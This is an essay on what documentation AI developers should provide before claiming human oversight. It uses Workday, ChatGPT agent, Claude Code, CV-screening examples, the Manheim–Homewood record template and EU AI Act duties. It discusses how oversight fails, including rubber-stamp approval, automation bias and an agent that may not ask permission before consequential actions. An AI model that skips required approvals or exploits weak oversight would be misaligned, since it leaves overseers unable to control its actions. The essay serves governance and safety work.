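# What documentation should be required before an AI developer can claim its system is under human oversight

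## What it means to say that an AI system is under human oversight

An AI system is under human oversight when people watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers and companies treat this as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and developers tell customers, regulators and the public that a human is keeping watch. Such statements, called oversight claims, are easy to make but hard to check, which raises the question of what developers should have to document before making them.

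Workday sells employers recruiting software with AI features that compare applicants with a job posting. *Trust by Design*, its public statement on AI, says that customers retain "full control and human oversight" when they hire. *Demystifying AI in Hiring* describes Workday as a developer that "always keeps humans in the loop". The humans are the customer's recruiters. Neither page says how many applications a recruiter reads, whether anyone opens the ones the software rates poorly, or what sort of mistake a recruiter could spot.

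OpenAI made its own version of the claim when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) told users, "You're always in control". The agent would ask permission before consequential actions such as a purchase, and the user would have to watch it carry out certain critical tasks, such as sending emails. The user is the overseer here, but OpenAI trained the model to ask for permission, so the user gets a request only when the model recognises an action as consequential. The announcement gives no figure for how often the model fails to ask when it should.

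Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts "keeping humans in control" first among its principles for agents (AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task). It is more open than the other two about the weak point of human approval, acknowledging in a post that users sometimes tune out approval requests when a task takes dozens of actions. The company does not say in that post how often this happens or what users miss.

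### Who makes the claim and who supplies the humans

The developer is the organisation that builds a system (the "provider" in EU law), and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Developers usually make the oversight claim, but deployers usually supply the people who do the overseeing. For example, Workday builds recruiting software, but the recruiters who use it work for Workday's more than 11,500 customers.

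In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, age, sex and disability. Workday denies it, and as of January 2026 the court had made no substantive findings against the company. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday told the court that it was a software vendor that had made none of the disputed decisions, and that each customer switches on and configures the features. This position is consistent with Workday's public statements, and it means that the company vouching for the oversight does not employ the people who carry it out.

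Applicants are in a worse position to check, because about the best evidence they can get from outside is the time stamp on an email. Derek Mobley, the first plaintiff, points to a rejection he received in the middle of the night, within an hour of applying. HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* recounts that the court thought this supported his allegation that the decision was automated. The court let his claims of discriminatory effect proceed, but it did not find that no human had looked at his application.

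Developers often don't know whether a person is overseeing their system. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) from customers' agents. They had Claude judge from the context whether a person was involved, and it found some sign of one in 73% of cases. When the researchers checked its judgements by hand, they found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so they treat their estimates as an upper bound. But they also warn that customers may have people reviewing the results later, where Anthropic cannot see them. The figure could therefore be too high or too low, even though Anthropic set out to measure human involvement.

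Deployers can also remove human oversight that was sound when the developer designed it. Suppose a self-driving car relies on an adult passenger to take over in heavy rain. If the deployer starts using the car to take children to school without an adult, nobody in the car can safely take over, even though the software has not changed.

The developer can still do some of this work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies the system's behaviour across many cases and retrains or redesigns it. It adds a compliance layer, whose staff enforce legal and contractual duties. The phrase "human oversight" covers both real-time and systemic work, but a developer could honestly claim to do the systemic work while knowing nothing about the real-time work at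 its customers' offices.

### Control and oversight

Companies add to the confusion by using "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Workday joins the two in one phrase. Anthropic presents the approval of an agent's plan as a form of human control, then a few lines later as a level of oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that lawmakers and standards bodies are no more careful, and warns that requirements for "human oversight" may make this vagueness part of regulation.

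Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by timing and purpose. Control consists of the technical and operational measures that people set before a system runs, or apply while it runs, to prevent a failure. Engineers control a fuel injector by fixing its limits in advance, because it works too fast for anyone to intervene. Oversight, in the narrow sense, is review after the event, together with the management and governance around the system. Its purpose is to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it is exercising oversight. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight.

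Under these definitions, oversight prevents a failure only when it can trigger a control. For example, an alarm that alerts an operator to strange behaviour can help prevent harm if the operator can then halt the system, but otherwise it only makes the harm known.

The boundary between control and oversight is not always clear. Suppose an inspector at the end of a factory line rejects faulty parts. Managers can describe the line as an automated process overseen by a person, or as a larger system with human control built in. Manheim and Homewood accept either description as long as the managers state the method and its goals clearly. Gaube and colleagues draw the line elsewhere and count live intervention as part of human oversight. So does the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*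 (2025) treats the moment before an output takes effect as the one that can matter most. Because usage varies this much, a customer who reads that a product is "under human oversight" cannot tell whether the developer is promising to stop errors or to look into them later.

### In, on and after the loop

A second set of terms describes when the person is involved. A human in the loop decides each case, and nothing takes effect until that person approves it. A human on the loop watches while the system acts and can step in, as pilots do with automatic flight guidance. A human after the loop reviews automated decisions once they have been made, for instance by hearing an appeal.

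A single product can involve more than one of these positions, and users move between them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of every action by default, which puts the user in the loop. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. The interruptions are consistent with that interpretation, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply be setting harder tasks. A developer who described only the default setting would poorly describe what many regular users do.

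A person in the loop may approve every decision and still catch very little, even though this sounds like the strongest of these positions. Manheim and Homewood argue that someone whose job is to approve decisions the computer has in effect already made supplies a veneer of oversight on an automated process. They also doubt that anyone can meaningfully supervise, in real time, the changes a language model makes to complex software, since even the programmers who maintain such software often don't understand what a change will do.

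### What an overseer needs

So the position of the human settles less than it seems to. What matters more is whether that person is able to do the job, and the most careful account of this comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the premise that the main point of oversight is to reduce risk. An overseer is effective, on their definition, if and only if four conditions hold:

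- Causal power: the overseer can change the system's behaviour or its effects. A broken stop button fails this test, and so does an organisation that routinely ignores the overseer's objections.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
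- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and has no competing interest that pulls the other way.

An arrangement can fail one of these conditions while meeting the rest. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group. The EDPS points out that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied, so its members lacked causal power, however much they knew. The recruiters in Workday's claim face a different difficulty. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and guard against unfair rankings. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and the manager's intentions may no longer fit the role of overseer.

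Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also the conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome. An overseer who does not meet them is therefore the wrong person to blame when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but with no real ability to prevent it, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

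Epistemic access is especially fragile because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In the definition Sterz and colleagues use, people treat the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is not simply laziness. When a system is nearly always right, turning one's attention to other work is a reasonable thing to do, and the bias is strongest with exactly such systems. After a long run without trouble the habit can harden into what psychologists call learned carelessness. Improving the AI can thus make its overseer worse. (People also err in the other direction and override outputs that were correct.)

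Automation bias also blurs the line between advice and decision. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but observers reported that the scores guided what they did. These reports do not measure how often officers followed a wrong score, but they show that the statement "a human makes the final decision" can be true and still tell an outsider little about how much a tool influences that decision.

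Oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues do not try to settle how effective it must be for a given use. A developer who claims that its system is under human oversight has to take some position on that, even if only by implication.

### What a developer could be asked to write down

Manheim and Homewood hold that a developer has to make a case that its system is under meaningful supervision, because merely stating that there is a human in the loop does not show this. The developer could be asked to describe the kind of supervision, the risks it addresses, the ways it can fail, and the reasons to think it will work.

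For recruiting software, the answers might be as follows. The kind of oversight is a recruiter in the loop, who reads the software's assessment before rejecting anyone. The risk is that the software rates a qualified applicant poorly because of, say, a career gap caused by illness. The oversight fails if recruiters read only the top of the list, or if they read all of it but trust the score. There must also be a reason to expect the oversight to work, such as a rule that recruiters assess a sample of applications before they see any score, or a trial showing that they notice bad assessments. In its public statements, Workday partly answers the first question and barely addresses the rest.

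How much of this a developer should have to document, and in what form, is where people disagree. There are five main views.

Under the most modest view of what to require, the developer fills in a structured record for each method of supervision, similar to a template that Manheim and Homewood propose. Under a second view, familiar from European product law, the developer mainly provides design documents and instructions to show that it built the system for people to oversee and to tell deployers how to do it. Others want tests of the overseers themselves. Sterz and colleagues trace to the scholar Ben Green the demand for evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. Under the most demanding view, the developer must make a full argument that the supervision is sufficient for the risk, possibly as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence,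 that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some doubt that documentation helps much, because a developer can produce all of these documents for an arrangement that is still an "empty procedural shell", a phrase Manheim and Homewood take from the legal scholar Riikka Koulu.

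## The case for a written record of each method, its risks and its failures

A developer that has worked out which errors a reviewer can catch and how long each case takes to read can claim human oversight, but so can one that has only added an "approve" button, and customers can't tell the difference from the claim alone. Manheim and Homewood therefore argue that a developer should back its claim with documentation that is public or that outsiders have reviewed, and should explain clearly why its oversight arrangement is sufficient. Otherwise, they write, the claim is "indistinguishable from performative safety-washing", a show of safety in place of real work on the risk.

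The case for a written record holds even if no developer lies. Without one, outsiders have no reason to trust a careful developer's true claim more than a careless developer's claim, so the careful developer gets no credit for its work. The careful developer should also find the record fairly easy to write, since it already knows most of what belongs in it.

Organisations can also be sincerely wrong about their own arrangements. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated hiring. Most of them thought their software only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence indicated employers were in practice using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered to show the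 regulator how they hire, and the ICO did not audit them, so this evidence cannot establish how common the mistake is.

The idea of documenting oversight is not new. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a catalogue for assessing AI systems by risk area, including a group of checks on autonomy and control. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in a voluntary playbook that organisations document the requirements, roles and responsibilities for human oversight. Manheim and Homewood go further than NIST because they want the developer to write down how each method of supervision can fail.

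### The seven fields

Most systems combine several methods of supervision, which cover overlapping risks, so Manheim and Homewood propose a separate record with seven fields for each method. A simple example, an AI agent that issues refunds for an online shop, shows how a weak entry differs from a strong one.

The name or description of each method should let a reader picture what happens. "A member of the shop's staff approves each refund above £200 before the agent pays it" is a much stronger entry than "human oversight".

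Under time-scope and type, the developer states whether the method works before use, during use or after the event, and whether it is control or oversight. Manheim and Homewood also ask whether it works through technology, through people and procedures, or through governance. "During use; human control, because no money moves until an employee approves" is a much better entry than "Continuous oversight throughout the lifecycle", which commits the developer to nothing. If staff instead reviewed last week's refunds, the entry would be "after the event; oversight", and the shop would know that it might have to recover money it had already paid out.

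The risks should come from the developer's risk register, its list of identified risks. Each should be as specific as "a customer persuades the agent to refund an item they never bought", because an entry as vague as "inappropriate outputs" doesn't help a reader spot what the method misses. For example, a fraudster who asks for £150 forty times never triggers the approval rule. Manheim and Homewood add that the developer should specify how fast each failure happens, how severe the harm is and how easily someone can detect it.

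"Human in the loop" is a weak entry for human involvement because it doesn't specify the person's role. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person may be approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions or inspecting the final result, each with different information and a different workload. A strong entry would be: "Two employees on each shift see the order history and the customer's messages, have three minutes per request, and can refuse without asking a manager." *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends similar detail for safety-critical decisions, including a minimum budget for review, access to the primary evidence and a named person responsible from end to end. The power to refuse also matters legally. In *Algorithms in the hiring room*, the law firm Browne Jacobson summarises the UK test for meaningful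 involvement as whether a person can genuinely influence the outcome before it takes effect, with the authority and competence to change it.

Feasibility conditions state what must be true for the method to work. "No more than 20 requests an hour reach each employee" is a stronger condition than "Staff receive suitable training", because anyone can see that 30 requests an hour would leave employees less than three minutes for each, while it is hard to imagine a developer ever finding that training was unsuitable. Real-time methods always require that the harm take longer to arrive than the person needs to understand the problem and react. For the self-driving car on the school run, the entry would be "an adult is in the car".

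"Human error may occur" is the standard weak entry under failure modes. Manheim and Homewood offer lists to start from. Their list for human control includes alert fatigue, boredom, fading skills and failure to notice problems fast enough. Their list for management review after the event includes late detection, irreversible harm, internal pressure and misdiagnosis of the cause. They warn that the lists are incomplete, so copying them out still produces a weak entry. A strong entry describes the specific job: "Late in a shift, employees approve requests without opening the order history. The agent's summary sounds convincing and omits the detail that would have revealed the fraud." *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, notes repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent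 enough.

Finally, the review plan sets out how and when someone will check that the method still works. A strong plan names a person, a date and a measurement, and lists events that would bring the date forward, such as a new version of the model or a new use for it. "We review our processes regularly" is weak because it specifies none of these. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measurement to use when nothing better exists, which is the share of errors that reach a reviewer, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer notices and the share of those noticed that someone corrects. Whoever checks the method should look for errors the designers never anticipated as well as the ones they planned for.

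### A record for a CV-screening system

As an invented example, a developer sells CV-screening software to employers. One customer receives 10,000 applications for 100 roles, the same numbers as a company described in the ICO's *Key findings*. The software scores each application and proposes to reject the 8,000 that fall below a cut-off. In many real systems, no recruiter would review those rejections. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that an employer may reject a low-scoring application before a recruiter can review it. This customer's recruiters read the 1,000 applications closest to the cut-off, and a random 350 of the other 7,000, before rejecting any of them. The developer's record of this method might look like this.

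| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Recruiters review a selection of proposed rejections before the employer sends them. |
| Time-scope and type | During use. Human control for the 1,350 rejections that recruiters read. For the other 6,650, the random sample is only a check on the error rate, unless it triggers the hold described under "Review plan". |
| Risks mitigated | The software gives a qualified applicant a low score because it misreads a career gap, a foreign qualification or an unusual layout. This method does not address bias against groups. |
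| Human involvement | A recruiter employed by the customer reads the CV and the job requirements, records a judgement, and only then sees the score. The recruiter can overturn the rejection without a manager's approval. |
| Feasibility conditions | Recruiters have five minutes per application, about 113 hours in total. They know the requirements of the role. The employer sends no rejections until the review is over, and sets no targets that reward agreement with the software. |
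| Failure modes | Recruiters run short of time and approve in bulk. They look up the score first and defer to it. They misjudge the same unfamiliar qualifications that the software misjudges. A qualified applicant is among the 6,650 whose CVs nobody reads. |
| Review plan | The customer's head of recruitment and a named engineer at the developer check the results after every hiring round, and after any change to the model or the cut-off. If recruiters overturn more than 10 of the random 350, the employer holds all unsent rejections and recruiters read them. |

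The most important thing a customer learns from this record, and could not learn from the phrase "human in the loop", is that 6,650 people receive a rejection that no human has looked at. Reading all 8,000 would take about 667 hours, which is presumably why the customer chose a sample. The ICO found that this tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people. It also expects employers that use human review to apply it consistently to every candidate within a hiring stage. The customer may therefore have a legal problem, which it can discover from the record before it buys.

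Reaching the threshold of 10 overturned decisions in a random sample of 350 rejections would suggest about 190 similar mistakes among the 6,650 that nobody read, and more if the recruiters miss some.

The developer cannot vouch for all of this alone. It can build the software so that the score stays hidden until the recruiter has recorded a judgement, but it does not set the recruiters' hours or targets. Each customer would have to confirm that it meets the feasibility conditions, and the developer's claim would hold only for customers that did.

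### A risk that recruiters cannot see

Half of the 10,000 applicants are women. The software proposes to reject 3,800 of the men and 4,200 of the women, so 24% of the men go forward but only 16% of the women. A recruiter who opens one rejected woman's CV sees somebody who falls a little short of the requirements, much like the rejected men. Perhaps the software marks people down for part-time work, which more of the women have done. The recruiter couldn't tell this from a single CV, and even with unlimited time could find every rejection defensible.

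The developer therefore needs a different method for this risk, with its own record. An analyst compares scores and rejection rates across groups, looking at applicants with similar qualifications because a gap in the rates does not prove bias by itself. The method is control if the analyst makes the comparison before the employer sends the rejections and can hold them. A monthly comparison is oversight, and it mostly protects later applicants. Either is feasible only if enough applicants disclose their sex or ethnicity and the groups are large enough to compare. The method fails if the analyst finds a gap but nobody has the authority to change the scoring. The review plan could require a fresh comparison whenever the developer retrains the model or a customer changes what it is looking for.

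The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes employers using methods of this kind, including monthly reviews and dashboards that track bias, though the regulator's overall findings suggest that only a few employers regularly review outcomes for bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that employers need both methods because approving each decision becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and reviewing aggregate results reveals harm to an individual late. A developer would be wrong to list bias among the risks that even diligent recruiters catch.

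### A broader template and its four trials

The seven fields cover the method well but leave out much of the workplace around it. A recruiter can have every power in the table and still answer to a manager who cares only about speed. Gaube and colleagues designed a template that includes the workplace, which grew out of a seminar in Germany in 2025. It has three parts:

- The task layer covers the job that the AI does or assists: its goals and risks, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation they work in.
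- The oversight layer covers the job of overseeing: its purpose, its tools, its organisation, and the skills, authority and intentions of its staff.
- The process covers how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

Users complete the oversight layer and the process separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, so a full version has 28 entries, most with several points to consider. The template still has no entry for reviewing the oversight arrangement itself, which Manheim and Homewood's short record includes.

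Small teams of the paper's authors tried the template on four kinds of system. In the hiring case, software transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for fit. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager oversees individual cases using a tool that warns of bad audio, a technician monitors results across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems concern fairness.

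Writing down the roles and decision thresholds helped the team find a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each of two designated overseers might leave it to the other to act. The completed form gives some idea of how this could happen. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the software, but all the overseers act at their own discretion, with no fixed threshold at which any of them must act. The team concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions, but the form does not include them.

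The air traffic control team found a similar weakness. Controllers oversee the AI continuously, since every decision to accept or override its advice counts as oversight, and supervisors watch across several sectors of airspace. The team listed heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as ways this could fail. It also noted that many organisations keep a basic backup, with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely, for when the normal systems become unusable. The team added its own section on how to evaluate the arrangement, which partly makes up for the missing review entry.

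Automated insulin delivery is unusual because the main overseer is the patient. The device adjusts the background dose of insulin by itself, often while the patient is asleep, and the patient has to respond to its alarms. For a child, the overseer may be a parent or a school nurse. Clinicians look for longer-term patterns about every three months. The team identified alarm fatigue and patients trusting the device over their own symptoms as risks. They did not fill in a compliance layer, even though they noted that medical regulators supervise these devices heavily.

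For diagnostics, the team described software that flags possible bleeding and other urgent findings on head scans. A radiologist can override it on any scan, while senior staff look for patterns across many patients. The team recorded usefully specific failure modes: a missed bleed may falsely reassure the radiologist, and a technical fault may stop a scan from reaching the AI. It also recorded uncertainty about when a radiologist must intervene.

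Gaube and colleagues conclude that the template helped in all four cases and brought out risks that people might otherwise have overlooked. This is plausible, and the hiring case is a good example. But the people who filled in the forms had also co-written the template, and Gaube and colleagues report no measurements of whether overseers went on to catch more errors. They also tell users to add, change and omit points freely. This is sensible in a design workshop, but a customer comparing two products needs both developers to answer the same questions.

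### Five levels of maturity

A set of records can be good in parts and poor in others, so Manheim and Homewood also propose a five-level scale. They adapted it from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (2023), which describes how well organisations practise responsible AI. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues based that model's 24 dimensions on interviews and focus groups with over 90 specialists and practitioners. Manheim and Homewood rewrote the levels of its dimension on mitigating risks to apply to supervision, and they report no test of the new version.

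At level 1, a team uses supervision methods without defining the risks or measuring anything, and publishes nothing about the methods. Manheim and Homewood say outsiders should treat supervision at this level as safety-washing.

A level 2 team publishes its methods and may even have a complete risk register, but the methods do not address the key risks. Often the team wrongly claims that they do. The CV-screening developer would be at level 2 if it published only the record of recruiter review and told customers that this addressed bias.

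To reach level 3, a team has to match risks to methods publicly and correctly. The developer would move towards this level by adding the group comparison and saying plainly that recruiters cannot detect bias. A document with a false match stays at level 2, however long or polished it is.

A level 3 team lacks a full process for monitoring all the important risks. A level 4 team weighs trade-offs and publishes its mitigations along with the model, but it covers only some stages of development, or has neither continuous monitoring nor reviews it committed to in advance. A level 5 team closes these gaps. It addresses every relevant risk it has identified and those that developers of similar systems have disclosed. It publishes its mitigations before even its own staff start using the system, and it watches for new uses and unknown risks. At this level, the CV-screening developer would study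 the failures of rival products and notice if a customer began using the scores to decide promotions.

### Plausible but false entries

Whether a team is at level 2 or level 3 depends on whether its documents are correct, and an outsider often can't tell that by reading them. This is the view's main weakness. Someone who had never met a recruiter could have written every entry in the CV-screening record, and a language model could have drafted it from a product description in about a minute.

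UK data protection law requires a similar document, in which organisations assess the impact of risky uses of personal data before they begin. The ICO found that not all the employers it spoke to had completed a full assessment in time, and many of the assessments it reviewed fell short of the legal minimum. This is evidence of carelessness, not fraud, but a careless record can mislead a customer just as badly. A developer can also accurately describe a reviewer's formal powers when the reviewer has no practical chance of using them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight".

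Manheim and Homewood reply that, in addition to keeping the record, developers should make it public or open it to external review, partly because companies have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them. They also want developers to set the dates and measures for reassessment in advance. A developer who has promised to stop at 10 overturned rejections cannot easily decide, after finding 30, that 30 is acceptable.

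This reply is stronger than it may look, because a specific entry can be shown to be false, unlike a slogan such as "humans remain in control". If the record specifies five minutes per application and the software's logs show that recruiters got through all 1,350 in 20 hours, they spent about 53 seconds on each. An investigator could tell from the logs alone that the feasibility condition failed.

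An entry in a written record can be checked only if what it describes leaves a trace and somebody with access to the evidence looks. The time a recruiter spends on a review leaves a trace, but the quality of their attention mostly doesn't, and nor does a manager's hint that overturning too many rejections is bad for one's career. *LAAF* notes that oversight depends on the reviewers' capacity and expertise, and on whether the institution will accept the consequences of an override. The oversight mechanism itself can't guarantee any of these. A written record doesn't ensure that its entries are true, but it is worth having because it makes lying riskier and carelessness easier to find.

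### Saying that there is no supervision

Developers can also be honest by saying that a system has no supervision. Manheim and Homewood accept that supervision is sometimes impossible, or costs more than the risk justifies. In those cases, they ask the developer to say so clearly and explain why, including the costs and benefits.

Manheim and Homewood's main example is the open-weight chatbot, whose underlying model anyone can download and run. The developer generally has no oversight of how others use the model, and they can remove its built-in controls by training it further. Manheim and Homewood consider this reasonable, but they think the developer should justify releasing such a model. The developer might argue that nobody can misuse the model in certain ways, that misuse by others is not its responsibility, or, most commonly, that the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits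 of openness. They add that this may soon change for the most advanced models.

The paper also discusses AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models. The models have their own safeguards against dangerous material and the game adds little risk, so supervising the game is arguably unnecessary. But the paper warns that developers can easily call entertainment harmless without thinking about what their product does, so the reasons for going without supervision matter here too.

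The CV-screening developer could use this option for part of its system. Some employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the software filters out everyone who answers no. The ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. The developer could write "no human review", give that reason, and mention the remaining risk that an applicant ticks the wrong box.

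The same entry would be harder to justify for the 6,650 unread rejections, but it would still be more useful than a vague claim of oversight. Many of the employers in the ICO's study did not realise they were making automated decisions, so they had not told applicants about them or set up the safeguards the law requires. They would have been much more likely to notice if their records had contained the words "nobody reads these applications".

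## The case for design documents and instructions, as in European product law

Developers are free to ignore the record that Manheim and Homewood propose. But the EU legally requires documents about human oversight, using the method it already applies to machinery, toys and medical devices. The manufacturer designs a product to meet a set of requirements, writes a technical file to show that it does, and supplies instructions so that buyers can use it safely. One of the AI Act's requirements is that people can oversee the system.

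These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are classified mainly by their purpose. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT agent are not on the list. Their developers can claim that users are in control without preparing such a technical file, although separate duties and a code of practice cover the underlying models.

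### What the developer has to build

The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

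The developer can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The developer of the CV-screening software could hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a judgement, and could specify that the employer allow five minutes per application. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The developer must also supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

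- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Being able to override or halt the system gives people causal power, and understanding the system and its output gives them epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias is relevant to self-control, though people can know about the bias and still fail to resist it. None of the five abilities covers the overseer's intentions, such as those of a recruiter whose bonus depends on speed.

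Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. For every other high-risk use, the developer and deployer decide how many overseers are enough.

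### What goes into the technical file

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the developer to write the technical file before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including two on human oversight. The developer must assess what oversight measures are needed, and must describe those measures in detail in a part of the file on how people monitor and control the system. Both the assessment and the description must cover the technical features that help deployers interpret the output.

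The file covers some of the four things a customer needs to know about an oversight claim much better than others.

| Element | What the file must contain | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of supervision | The oversight measures needed, including help with interpreting outputs | Whether each measure is control or oversight in the narrow sense |
| Risks | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk, and a description of the risk management system | An explicit match between each risk and the measure that addresses it |
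| Failure modes | The limits of the AI system, including its accuracy for particular groups | The ways in which the oversight itself can fail, such as overload or bulk approval |
| Reasons it should work | An assessment of which measures are needed | Measurements of how many errors the overseers catch |

A strict regulator could dispute the last entry. The developer has to demonstrate compliance with Article 14, which requires effective oversight, and that is hard to do without evidence about the overseers. Annex IV also requires signed and dated test reports, and the metrics the developer used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other relevant requirements, which include human oversight. But the annex does not say that a developer must have a metric for oversight. On the more natural reading, a developer can comply by providing a report on the software's accuracy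 and a good description of the override button.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, added the phrase "failure modes" to the Act. If a second company changes a system so much that the company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk product, the original developer must tell it about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the developer had clearly ruled out such a change. This requirement helps the second company, but it covers the AI's failures and not those of the people watching it.

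For the CV-screening software, the file would have to cover the recruiters' review and the risk that the software misjudges people with career gaps. The developer would not be expressly required to state that recruiters may approve rejections in bulk, or that 6,650 applicants receive a rejection nobody has read.

Few people are allowed to see the file. It is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale. The Omnibus notes that, of the high-risk uses the Act lists by purpose, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. A developer of recruiting software therefore assesses its own file, and an authority may read it later. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. Article 11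 gives no such access to customers, job applicants or the public. Manheim and Homewood wanted documentation to be public or reviewed by outsiders, but the EU guarantees neither before sale for most high-risk software.

The original Act let small and medium-sized firms submit their documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms. How much these firms will have to write about oversight depends on that form.

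### What the customer receives and has to do

Developers must give customers instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*. The instructions must cover the oversight measures, the system's purpose and expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks, and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A developer that knows its software misreads foreign qualifications should therefore warn employers.

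The accuracy figures describe the software on its own. Suppose that, according to the instructions, it agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 92% of applications. An employer can tell from this that the software gets about one application in twelve wrong by the panel's standard, but not whether its own recruiters would notice the errors. That depends on how those recruiters work, which the developer may never have studied.

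The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. An investigator could use those logs to find out whether recruiters rushed their reviews.

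It is less certain that rushed reviews would break the law, because Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the developer's oversight measures. An employer could argue that this lets it decide how many recruiters to assign. The developer could answer that five minutes per application is part of the measure, so a much quicker review does not carry it out. That argument would be much stronger if the instructions specified the five minutes, and the developer has little excuse for omitting a condition on which its own claim depends.

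Some deployers must also write a document. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected and how it could harm them. They must also describe how they are implementing human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A city council that screened job applicants with the software would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer would not.

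This assessment comes closer than the developer's file to describing what the overseers will do in a real workplace, but it is still only a description. The deployer must notify the authority of the results. The European Commission's AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for deployers, and *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, invited comments until 15 January 2027. The notice also asked for volunteers to try the draft on their own systems, which could show whether the questions produce useful information about oversight.

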